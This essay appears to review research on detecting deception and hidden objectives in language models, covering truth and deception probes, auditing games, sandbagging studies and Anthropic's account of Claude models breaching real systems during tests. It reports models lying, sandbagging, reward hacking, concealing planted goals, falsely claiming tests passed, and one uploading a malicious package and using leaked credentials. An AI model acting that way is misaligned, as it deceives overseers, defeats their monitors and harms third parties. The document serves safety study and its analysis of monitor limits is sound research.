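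Use is the hardest standard to test, and the accuracy of Azaria and Mitchell's probe is not evidence that the model uses what the probe detects. Marks and Tegmark tested use with their own probes by editing a model's supposed truth representation and checking whether the model changed its answer about whether a statement was true. A direction that only controls whether the model writes "True" or "False" could pass this test. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest a more demanding test, in which a user is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If an edit makes the model represent "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, the model should recommend the newspaper. That answer would be hard to explain unless the model used the representation as a belief.

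### Three things a "deception" signal can track

A model can read or write about deception without deceiving anyone. An article on fraud law is about deception but doesn't mislead its readers. If a user asks for a scene in which Iago gives Othello friendly advice, Iago is deceiving Othello, and the user knows it. By contrast, a coding agent that sees its tests fail and reports "All tests passed" may be trying to mislead its user.

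A "deception" feature could respond to the topic of deception, to a character's deception, or to the model's own intent to mislead, which is what safety teams mainly want to detect. Researchers can separate these possibilities by testing the feature on examples such as a law article about deception that contains no lies, Iago's deceptive advice, which never mentions lying, and an agent's deceptive report that looks just like an honest one.

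*AgentDecept* (2026) suggests how well a probe can do without detecting intent. The researchers replayed records of AI agents' actions through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on GLM's activations. The probe for falsification reached an AUC of 0.979 on records of Google's Gemini. But GLM was only reading about Gemini's actions, so its activations can't contain Gemini's intent. The probe must have relied on signs of falsification in the records, which a careful human reader might also have noticed.

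A model's activations may contain many signals of deception rather than one. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, trained linear probes to recognise when a model was arguing for a wrong answer, and the best were right more than 90% of the time. They found between 20 and nearly 100 useful directions, depending on the model, by repeatedly finding one, removing it from the activations and looking for another. Some of these may reflect things that merely accompany deceptive arguments, such as tone. Still, a monitor that checks only one direction could miss a lie that shows up in the others.

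*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that a single general probe improved AUC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe in hindsight for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. The choice of instructions for producing honest and deceptive training examples explained 70.6% of the variance in performance. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that these instructions capture deceptive intent rather than particular content. They may be right, but the probe could also have learned to recognise that the model had been told to lie.

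### How well deception probes work

In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that a linear probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies with false alarms on 1% of honest ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, rebuilt the probe at the UK's AI Security Institute. They trained it on activations from one layer of a model as the model repeated factual statements, instructed either to be honest or to deceive. The probe scores each token in a reply, and the reply counts as deceptive if the average score is above a threshold that only 1% of ordinary replies exceed.

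Cooney and colleagues could match the published result only by copying an apparent mistake in the original code, which set the threshold from individual tokens instead of whole replies. Long replies contribute more tokens than short ones, so the two methods can give different thresholds. Setting the threshold from whole replies lowered detection on a role-playing test from 96% to 73.2%, but did not make the probe worse at ranking replies.

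Liars' Bench, a collection of prompted and trained lies that Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025, was harder for this kind of probe. Cooney and colleagues report balanced accuracy close to chance in many of its settings. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so guessing gives 0.5. Some labels are doubtful, however. When an AI model rechecked the answers in one part of the benchmark, its results contradicted 34% of the lie labels.

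In their own tests, Cooney and colleagues first told 31 open models to lie in answer to trivia questions that the models could answer correctly under a neutral prompt. Lies by more capable models were generally easier to detect. The researchers then trained 13 model organisms, which are models with a deliberately added flaw. One assumes that the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. These models state their hidden beliefs in their written reasoning, so the researchers could check that a denial was a lie. The table gives the median balanced accuracy of three detectors on the two kinds of lie.

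| Detector | Prompted lies | Lies by model organisms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| A probe on the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| A classifier on answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Another model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the model organisms, partly because the researchers had kept only lies that were visible in that reasoning.

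Apollo's probe still had an AUC of 0.75 on the model organisms, so it usually ranked lies above honest replies, but its threshold, set on ordinary chat, no longer suited these models. The probe also did no better than chance when the researchers prompted a model, rather than training it, to hide what it knew about the user's gender. Training therefore can't fully explain the probe's failure, and the type of lie must matter too.

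### Larger probes and harder lies

The best results so far come from the safety organisation FAR.AI. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect knowing falsehoods (statements the model believes are false) rather than judge intent. They assembled 163,016 transcripts in which the text shows whether the final reply is false, for example because a tool's output contradicts it. Their largest probe is a small transformer that can combine activations from six layers and many tokens.

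To score an agent's action, the researchers add a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and fill in the answer for the model, once as "Yes" and once as "No". A suspicious situation raises the probe's score for both answers, so subtracting one score from the other removes that effect. On tests in which agents secretly worked on a second task, the best probes had an AUC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The gap was much wider at a strict threshold that allowed false alarms on 1% of steps, where one type of probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of Qwen3.5-397B's bad steps than a monitor built on Kimi K3. This is strong evidence that probes can help catch sabotage. But the researchers had instructed the agents to pursue the second task, so the tests don't show that a probe would detect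 a plan the model had formed for itself.

A second experiment tests whether a probe responds only to the text. Two model organisms deny having the same hidden goal, but only one has it. With the written reasoning removed, their transcripts have the same structure, yet a probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUC of 0.995. Two differently trained models could have different activations for reasons unrelated to lying, so the experiment also compared denials within each model. The probe usually scored a model's denials of its own goal higher than its denials of goals it didn't have. These denials differ in topic, but the topic was constant in the first comparison, so the two results support each other.

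The AUC for this second comparison was above 0.9 for five of the eight model organisms. Seven of the eight were Cooney's, and earlier probes had done much worse on those. Part of the improvement may come from cleaner examples, because Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only lies that a monitor could detect in the model's reasoning and honest denials that the monitor didn't flag. A much simpler method, which asks the model whether it had been truthful and compares the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no", worked about as well. Its median AUC was 0.913, against 0.908 for the largest probe.

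The failures may reflect the models as much as the probes. For a model trained to do badly at maths on purpose, the AUC was 0.63. It rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the model's hidden behaviour, which suggests that the model hadn't otherwise connected the question with its own behaviour. Another model promotes a fictional cloud provider to enterprise customers but behaves normally with free users. The probe flagged 94% of its false denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of its denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona serving free users may not "believe" it has the goal. If so, an auditor who questioned only that persona could pass a dangerous model even with a perfect lie detector.

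### The labelling problem

To measure how often a detector catches deception, researchers need examples known to be deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have suitable examples. The dangerous case is strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief to achieve a goal. Labeling an example as strategic means making a claim about the model's beliefs and goals, which the output alone can't confirm.

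One difficulty is distinguishing strategic deception from a learned habit. A dog that whines to be let into the garden when it doesn't need the toilet may want its owner to believe that it does, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. Smith and colleagues see the same ambiguity in a model trained to assess loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language. It may have planned to fool the monitor, or it may only have acquired a habit of writing that way.

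Role-play also makes deception harder to identify. In one widely used honesty test, the model plays a secret service agent who must tell the President whether documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues told the model to stop role-playing and describe itself, it almost always dropped the character. The false assurance may therefore have been part of a performance rather than a lie.

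A prompt can also change what a model believes. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, the researchers found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. If Gemini believed it was Qwen, then "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake, and a deception detector that didn't flag it was correct.

Observers can usually assume that an animal has a goal such as food or safety, and work out from its actions what it believes. They often know neither the goals nor the beliefs of a language model, so many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour. Agents may be easier to study than chatbots because their actions can contradict their words. If an agent opens a log of failed tests and then reports success, it has very probably stated something it knew to be false, though its reason for doing so is still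 unclear.

Smith and colleagues find several ways around the problem useful but incomplete. Targeting known falsehoods removes the need to judge intent, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes. Training a belief into a model doesn't guarantee that the model holds it. A model's written reasoning often settles what it intended, but researchers can use it to label only the deception that the model puts into words.

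This last limitation can badly distort a detection rate. Suppose a detector catches 95 of 100 lies that models admit in their reasoning and 10 of another 100 that they don't. Researchers who can label only the admitted lies will report a detection rate of 95%, when the rate across all 200 is 52.5%. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge a similar circularity in their work. Proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection, so their tests can include only lies that some method can expose.

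### Rare lies and false alarms

Even with perfect labels, a good detector will raise mostly false alarms if deception is rare enough, for the same reason as with rare features. Suppose 1 reply in 10,000 is deceptive, and a detector catches 95% of deceptive replies and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. A million replies will include 100 deceptive ones, of which the detector flags 95. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 honest replies. Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real:

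95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94%

For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500. Testers would need roughly 30,000 honest replies with no false alarms to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

Few published tests come close to this. A probe can have a high AUC and still fall short, because AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones far too loose for use. The *AgentDecept* probe with an AUC of 0.979 caught 56.8% of falsified records at a false-alarm rate of 2%, but only 18.9% at 1%. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) tested five probes on kinds of deception unlike their training data. Their AUCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.72, and at a 1% false-alarm rate they caught 1.8% to 7.5% of the deception. If deception were as rare as in the example above, even the best of these would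 produce fewer than 10 real alarms in 10,000.

This is worse for agents because they take many steps. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of steps and the errors are independent, about 87% of the 200-step tasks that an agent does honestly will include at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87). Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that false alarms may be a problem in real use.

A detector like this can still be a useful first filter, since it leaves about 10,000 replies to examine instead of a million. A second detector with the same error rates but independent mistakes would keep about 90 of the real alarms and 100 of the false ones, so nearly half of the remaining alarms would be real. In practice, two probes will often flag the same honest replies, so the improvement will be smaller.

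### Models that describe activations in words

A probe detects only the property it was trained to detect. Researchers can ask more open questions with activation verbalisers, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in ordinary words. In one common design, researchers save an activation from the target model and insert it into the verbaliser's residual stream, alongside a question such as "What is the model trying to do?" They train the verbaliser on activations for which they know the right answer, for example because they wrote the target model's instructions. Karvonen and others introduced a general version, called activation oracles, in 2025. The natural language autoencoders described earlier are also verbalisers, but training them doesn't require known answers.

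A fluent answer may come from the activation or from the describer's own training. If the target model is given "the capital of France" and the describer outputs "Paris", the activation may have contained Paris, or it may have contained only the phrase and the describer supplied the answer.

Researchers can separate these possibilities by training the target on a fact that the describer hasn't learned, such as the invented fact that a woman called Ingrid Solberg grew up in Peru. If the describer outputs "Peru" when given the activation for her name, the information must have come from the target, whereas "Norway" would be a guess based on the name. In similar experiments in 2025, Li and colleagues found that descriptions often reflected the describer's knowledge instead of the target's. They also found that describers could do well on existing benchmarks without access to the target's activations,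 so a good benchmark score is weak evidence that a describer reads them.

This is a serious problem for questions about deception, because language models are trained on many stories about AIs with secret plans. A describer could answer "it is hiding its true goal" because that is how such stories go. Researchers should at least check that the describer answers differently when the same words are an honest denial. Cooney and colleagues list activation oracles among possible sources of evidence about a model's beliefs, but note that in practice it is hard to get reliable and general evidence from them. Hollinsworth and colleagues used them only as one of several checks on why their probe had failed on the model that underperforms at maths.

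### The Jacobian lens

In 2026 Anthropic's researchers introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which lists words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later in the text. It doesn't need a second model to write descriptions. An older method, the logit lens, applies the model's final scoring step directly to an activation from an earlier layer, ignoring everything the remaining layers would have done. The J-lens approximates those remaining layers with a single matrix, J, which is different for each layer it reads from.

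jspace, an open replication of the method, gives the calculation. For each layer, researchers measure how a small change in the residual stream at one token would change the final stream at that token and at later ones. They average these effects over many prompts and positions to get J, and then compute

word scores = U × norm(J × h)

Here h is the activation, norm is the model's usual rescaling step, and U is the matrix the model uses to turn its final stream into a score for every word. For Llama 3.1 8B, each J is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which jspace estimated from 1,000 prompts.

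Suppose the stream has only two numbers, and the final scores for "Paris" and "France" are the first and second. The logit lens reads an activation of (0, 1) as "France". If each unit of the second number leads later layers to add, on average over many prompts, 2 to the first, the J-lens turns (0, 1) into (2, 1) and puts "Paris" on top. But the J-lens applies the same average to every prompt, so it still shows "Paris" when the user has asked which country the Louvre is in, even though the later layers may not make that addition there.

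Anthropic's researchers found that the concepts the lens picks out have other properties of a "global workspace", a term from neuroscience for information that is widely available for reasoning and report. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes a test in which intervening on the model's representation of Spanish disrupted its ability to report and reason about the language being Spanish, but not its automatic processing of the language. In Harding's terms, this is evidence of use. The test also shows that a model can use information in a form the lens doesn't capture. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* describes the space of concepts the lens can express as an approximation to whatever space the model thinks in. A concept that never appears in the readout may therefore still influence the model.

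Outside tests have been mixed. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens in all 11 layers tested. This is weak evidence about larger models, because GPT-2 is small and old and the author estimated the matrices from 30 and then 150 text sequences, compared with about 1,000 in the original work. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* changes how the effects are computed and produced fewer incoherent words in early layers. Removing the directions that the R-lens found for intermediate steps of a calculation also affected the model more than removing the ones the J-lens found.

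Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, combined this improvement with others in the J++ lens. Some token positions give very noisy estimates, which spoil the J-lens average. The J++ lens therefore sorts each layer's activations into clusters, computes a separate matrix for each cluster and combines the matrices with learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters with poor readouts. A final filter removes spurious words. In Anthropic's evaluations, the J++ lens showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey present these results as preliminary. Discarding poor readouts makes sense when researchers know which steps to expect, but an auditor looking for something unexpected should also check what the filter removed.

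Even a lens that works well gives only a list of words, which the auditor must interpret. If "fake" appears near the top while an agent writes up its results, the agent may be inventing them, describing a dataset of fake news, or detecting signs that its test environment is artificial. The auditor would have to compare the readout with readouts from honest reports on similar subjects, then check whether removing the concept changes what the agent writes.

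## Looking for hidden objectives and reporting that none was found

An alignment audit combines readings of a model's activations with ordinary questioning to look for hidden objectives, which are aims the model pursues without disclosing them. A few convincing transcripts can support the claim that a model has a hidden objective, but it is much harder to support the claim that it has none. The credibility of that second claim depends on how often the same audit misses hidden objectives that exist.

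### The steps of an audit

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained a collection of models with hidden behaviours for auditors to find. One of them is sceptical about AI regulation whenever a user brings up specific legislation, but it doesn't admit this when asked. A successful audit of that model went roughly like this:

1. **Choose what to look for.** The auditor lists behaviours that would be worrying, such as deceiving users or favouring one government. An auditor with no particular suspicion starts with general questions.
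2. **Apply tools.** The auditor chats with the model and may also read its activations. Here an SAE showed features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of governments.
3. **Form a hypothesis.** The features suggested that the model might have an unusual attitude to AI policy.
4. **Confirm it by behaviour.** The auditor kept asking about policy until the model showed a bias against regulation that was specific to AI.
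5. **Report.** The auditor describes the behaviour and the evidence for it or, if nothing turned up, what the search covered.

The fourth step protects the auditor from misleading feature labels. Any model trained on news will have features for AI governance, whether or not it is biased towards one side. Once the bias appears in the model's answers, the finding no longer depends on how the auditor interprets those features.

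An audit that finds no hidden objective gives the auditor no behaviour to confirm, so its conclusion depends entirely on whether the auditor suspected the right things and whether the tools would have shown them.

### Games with a planted answer

Researchers play auditing games to measure how often audits succeed. A red team gives a model a flaw, and a blue team tries to find it without knowing what it is. In the best-known game, which Marks and others at Anthropic ran in 2025, the red team gave a model the objective of reward hacking, which means earning a high score in ways the developers didn't intend. The red team also trained the model to conceal this objective. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four blue teams found it.

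Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that some of the teams had used interpretability tools productively. That doesn't mean they needed the tools, since the teams could combine several methods. Three of the four teams succeeded, but four teams are too few to give a reliable detection rate. If every team had the same independent chance of success, the result would be consistent with any chance from about 19% to 99%.

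Anthropic later gave the same puzzle to AI agents. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and it often failed because it stuck with an early hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a tool for searching the model's training data were both key to the agents' success, but an outside auditor might have neither.

### The sandbagging game

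Models can also hide what they are able to do by deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous capabilities, which is called sandbagging. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, using a game run at the UK AI Security Institute. The red team prepared five models. Two were "password-locked", so they underperformed unless the prompt contained a password, which let the referee check that they had the ability. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to provoke false alarms.

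In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply deception probes. It classified one of the five models correctly. It flagged all three models that were not sandbagging and missed one of the two that were.

Prompting failed mainly because the red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model's answers. The probes did better, correctly indicating deception in one sandbagger across many tasks. But the odd habits also triggered the probes, and the blue team struggled to calibrate them and decide when to trust them.

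In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training on a single correct demonstration of a test question restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, which exposed the one the team had missed. But some models that were not sandbagging also improved, and the team still classified only two of the five models correctly.

The most useful result is therefore a way to prevent sandbagging. A developer can train every model on a few correct answers before testing it, without working out which models were sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend this in the short term. They also tried SAEs after the game, when everyone knew which models were sandbagging. The SAEs showed some promise, but the researchers don't consider this strong evidence that the blue team would have won with them. They also decline to estimate a detection rate, because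 they had only one blue team and ten models, counting those in an easier practice game.

### What interpretability added to plain questioning

Sheshadri and colleagues could run enough audits to estimate success rates because their auditor was an AI agent that started afresh each time. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, which included flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Half of the models learned their behaviour from chat transcripts that demonstrated it, and half from documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, the stronger of which also penalised confessions directly.

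The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It then made ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any of them was right.

| Tools given to the auditor | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and varied raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat and varied prompts for the model to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
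| Chat and varied openings that the model's reply must start with | 51.6% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to activations. They push the model out of its usual role as an assistant, in which it has learned to hide its objective. Each used a wide variety of prompts written by a second AI model. When the auditor had to write its own prompts, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

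Interpretability tools helped only with the easiest models. On models trained on documents and then given the weaker training against confession, the five tools raised the auditor's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made almost no difference on models trained on transcripts and given the same weaker training. On models with the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points. Steering models towards honesty hurt performance partly because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, which the auditor then investigated.

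Some effects on individual models were much larger than the averages. One version of the model was sceptical about AI regulation, and the auditor identified this in 1 run out of 16 with ordinary chat. SAEs raised this to 8, and activation oracles, which are general-purpose tools for describing activations, raised it to 14. But two of the prompting tools reached 15. No interpretability tool helped with the model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Asking that model to write the user's messages exposed it in 14 or 15 runs out of 16, because it kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic.

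Shone and Dunlap got a better result for interpretability in the audit described earlier, where neuron readings added 14 percentage points. Their auditor was Claude Opus 5.5, a far stronger model than Haiku 4.5. This may matter a great deal, because Haiku often failed to use the evidence it had, and a better auditor might have got much more out of the same tools. For example, when Haiku audited a model that cheats on programming problems by writing in the expected test answers, the SAE showed a feature for the input and output formats of such problems, but Haiku asked generic questions about puzzles and code.

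An audit can also miss a hidden objective because the auditor suspects the wrong thing. Some runs had access to summaries from Petri, an automated tester whose standard scenarios mostly involve opportunities for serious sabotage. These runs were better at finding models that defer to users who are wrong, succeeding 41 times out of 64, up from 17. But they found the models with strong views on animal welfare only 37 times, down from 60. Auditors who had read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often, and half of these auditors used those questions to pursue ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation.

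These success rates also come from an easier task than a real audit, because the auditor knew that every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour and never had to conclude that a model had none. The experiment therefore did not measure how often the same procedure would report a hidden behaviour in a model without one.

### What a clean result is worth

How much a clean result should reassure anyone depends on the audit's sensitivity, its false-alarm rate, and the prior. Sensitivity is the share of hidden objectives that the audit finds. The false-alarm rate is the share of models without a hidden objective that it flags. The prior is the probability, before the audit, that the model has a hidden objective.

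Suppose that the prior is 10%, the sensitivity is 75% and the false-alarm rate is 5%. Out of 1,000 models, 100 have a hidden objective, and the audit misses 25 of them. It also correctly passes 855 of the 900 innocent models. So 880 models pass, and 25 of those have a hidden objective:

(0.10 × 0.25) / (0.10 × 0.25 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 2.8%

If the sensitivity is only 30%, the audit misses 70 of the 100, and about 7.6% of the models that pass (70/925) have a hidden objective. A good audit cuts the risk by almost three quarters, while a poor one lowers it only slightly. The average success rate on the hardest group in *AuditBench* was 22.2%, and an audit with that sensitivity would leave a risk of 8.3%.

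Nobody knows the right numbers. The 75% detection rate matches the results of the four human teams, but they all examined the same model. The 5% false-alarm rate is optimistic compared with the sandbagging game, where the blue team flagged all three innocent models. The prior is a matter of judgement and greatly affects the result. Someone who starts at 50% would still have to put the risk at about 21% after a clean result from the better audit.

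Repeating the audit helps only if the second audit makes different mistakes. Two independent audits with 75% sensitivity would reduce the risk from 10% to about 0.8%. But if both use the same SAE and the same list of suspicions, the second will probably miss any objective that the first missed, and the risk may stay close to 2.8%.

Random behavioural testing, by contrast, can bound the failure rate without a prior. As the first section explained, no failures in 3,000 random trials puts the rate below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. That still allows up to about 1,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure, all drawn from the situations in which people will use the model.

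### Planted flaws and flaws that arise by themselves

Nearly all the evidence on sensitivity comes from flaws that researchers planted, which may be easier to find than natural ones. Minder and others (2025), cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, found that training on a narrow topic changes a small, readable part of a model's activations. An AI agent that compared the activations from before and after such training could work out the topic much better than one that only asked the model questions. The same comparison would not isolate a flaw that develops during the main training so neatly, because that training also changes thousands of other things about the model.

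Researchers can also plant only flaws they have thought of. An auditor from the same field is likely to think of them too, but may never suspect a flaw that no one anticipated.

*AuditBench* shows that the way a behaviour is planted in a model greatly affects whether tools find it. The best tool found over 80% of the behaviours that models had learned from documents but only about 31% of those learned from transcripts, even though the list of behaviours was the same in both groups. The overall figure of 58% therefore mostly reflects how many models of each kind the researchers made, and nobody knows which kind is more like a model with a natural flaw.

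Some planted flaws may be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues point out that their red team trained the sandbagging in directly, so the models never had to plan it in their written reasoning. A model that came up with the idea itself might reveal the plan in that reasoning. But it might also adapt when auditors tried to draw out its abilities, which a password-locked model can't do. Tests on planted flaws could therefore underestimate or overestimate an audit's sensitivity to natural ones, and a laboratory that quotes a sensitivity should give a range covering several kinds of planted flaw.

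### Amodei's brain scan and Nanda's reply

Amodei argued in 2025 that dangerous models can't be made safe without looking inside them. He reasoned that an auditor looking for deceit can't trust the model's behaviour, just as asking people whether they are terrorists reveals little. His long-run aim is a "brain scan" with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He bet strongly that interpretability would reach this aim within 5 to 10 years, and set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

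Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but Amodei believed that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. At a billion, the features found would be about 3% of the total.

Nanda, who had once held the same view, replied later in 2025. He agreed that outputs are unreliable evidence against a clever deceiver, but argued that people were holding behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability couldn't meet either. He gave several reasons:

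- **Missed features.** Tools such as SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly, and researchers can misread the features they do find.
- **No ground truth.** Nobody has a correct account of a large model's computation against which to check an explanation, so researchers have to rely on substitutes of uneven quality.
- **The long tail.** Alongside some clean structure, models seem to have a great mass of special cases and half-learned rules. Nanda guessed that deception would be in the clean part, but couldn't be sure.
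- **Proving a negative.** An auditor who finds no deception circuit may have overlooked it, and nobody can say whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model would be enough.

Models may also come to hide their computations from the tools that researchers are known to use.

One reader suggested a way to avoid having to prove a negative. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the 0.1% where a deception circuit might be. They would not have to show that the remainder was harmless, because it would not be running. Another reader agreed in principle but objected that existing explanations captured perhaps 20% to 50% of even the tiny pieces of models they covered.

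Nanda disagreed because he thought researchers currently use the word "understand" too loosely, though he said he might agree under a stricter definition. An SAE's reconstruction passes on the exact strength of every feature, and a label such as "politeness" doesn't explain why the strength is 5.37 on one input and 5.41 on another. Later layers could use that difference for something the researchers know nothing about. Thousands of individually sensible rules could also combine into something that makes no sense. Nanda was mainly concerned about whether anyone could carry out the idea at all, and he thought it would plausibly help if they could.

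A model reduced to the parts we understand would probably also be much less capable, since models predict text much worse when an SAE's reconstruction replaces their activations at even one layer. Few companies would want to release such a model.

Nanda's position on clean results is the better supported one so far. None of the audits described here reaches the sensitivity that a brain scan would need, and in *AuditBench* better prompting beat every interpretability tool. With a prior of 10% and the same false-alarm rate as before, even a scan that found 95% of hidden objectives would leave a 0.6% risk after a clean result. That would be a great improvement on current audits, but still not high reliability. Nanda wants to keep interpretability as one layer of defence among several. A method adds information if its mistakes differ from those of the other methods, even when it is no more accurate.

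### How Anthropic words its findings

Anthropic's published assessments rarely state flatly that a model has no hidden goal. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes the model as "the best-aligned of any model that we have trained to date" on essentially every available measure, which compares it only with Anthropic's earlier models. The company added that its methods could easily be inadequate for significantly more advanced systems.

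The closest thing to a negative finding is the heading "No dangerous coherent misaligned goals" in an Anthropic risk report from February 2026 or earlier. Each adjective narrows the claim, and the same heading acknowledges some context-dependent misalignment. The report supports the claim by explaining what earlier models and the training would lead one to expect, what the assessment found, and why the model couldn't have undermined the assessment. The last part is essential because a clean result is worthless if the model could have faked it. The report labels interpretability "exploratory".

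Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July 2026, reported "no new concerning alignment properties". "New" here means relative to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had judged to pose very low alignment risk, so any mistake about Fable 5 would carry over to Opus 5.

Six days later Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests. The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, whose test results Anthropic also applies to Fable 5. In the system card for the next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents. The July sentence about Opus 5 may still be true, but it is less reassuring now because the model used for comparison looks worse.

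Anthropic's wording for positive findings has varied too. In June it wrote that interpretability analyses "indicate" that Mythos 5 is aware that its reckless actions are transgressive while it carries them out. By September, when it wrote about the break-ins, it used "weakly suggest" for similar claims about what its models knew. The later wording fits the evidence better. The credential experiment showed that a feature can be active during a reckless act and carry a negative judgement of it, but this does not establish what the model is aware of.

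### Investigating a known incident

The September assessment covers four incidents, all in cybersecurity exercises built by the same outside company. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. In the worst case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that most Python software is installed from. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One leaked its credentials, which the model used to get into a real company's database.

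Such events were hard even to count. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access, and in August the company found a fourth incident there, from January. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first filter had flagged, and found nothing else as serious. By July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations affected in the first three incidents, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a separate case in the UK AI Security Institute's own testing, which is not among the four.

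The four incidents took place in seven runs. A random sample of 3,000 of the 481 million transcripts would have had about a 1 in 23,000 chance of including any of those runs. Yet when Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. A behaviour can be extremely rare across all uses but common in certain circumstances, so an average failure rate is a poor guide to the danger in an unusual situation.

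Anthropic's audits before release did not reveal misalignment this severe. The company had seen milder forms of the same recklessness and biased reasoning, but had never tested an exercise with mixed signs of being real and no permitted solution. This is only one case, but it is a rare measurement of how well an audit detects a flaw that nobody planted.

Anthropic's researchers used the transcripts to investigate whether Mythos 5 really believed it was in a simulation, as it kept writing. They showed each result the model had received to a fresh copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, while the model had clearly said so about only 1% during the incident.

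The researchers then restarted the model just before it committed to the PyPI plan and added evidence that the internet was real. This made the model more likely to note that its target might be real, from about 11% of runs to 88%. But it still went outside the permitted systems about as often as before, in roughly 45% of runs. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

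These experiments needed no access to activations, and they provide the best evidence in the assessment. They led Anthropic to withdraw part of its first account. In July it had written that Claude appeared to attack real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. In September it conceded that it should not have relied on Claude's statements to make such strong claims about Claude's beliefs.

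The interpretability evidence supports the same conclusion but is much weaker. The researchers used natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words, on 234 actions for which the model's reasoning called the environment simulated. For 44 of them, or 19%, the descriptions included the idea that the environment was real, although the surrounding text did not. Anthropic acknowledges that these descriptions can be invented. A useful comparison would be the same count on runs where the environment really was simulated.

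A second model, which Anthropic uses only internally, broke into another company's systems. When asked whether it would continue if it knew its target was real, it said no in 225 of 300 replies, but in 210 of those it carried on with the task anyway. In 10 of the 210, the descriptions repeatedly suggested that the model was making excuses to continue. The researchers found no reliable sign of this in replies where the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped, but this comparison is weak if there were few such replies. If they were only the other 15 of the 225, then even at the same rate of 10 in 210, the researchers would see no sign in any of them about half the time (0.952^15 ≈ 0.48). Anthropic calls the results for Mythos 5 inconclusive on their own. It puts more trust in the models' written reasoning and answers to questions, because researchers have more experience interpreting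 them.

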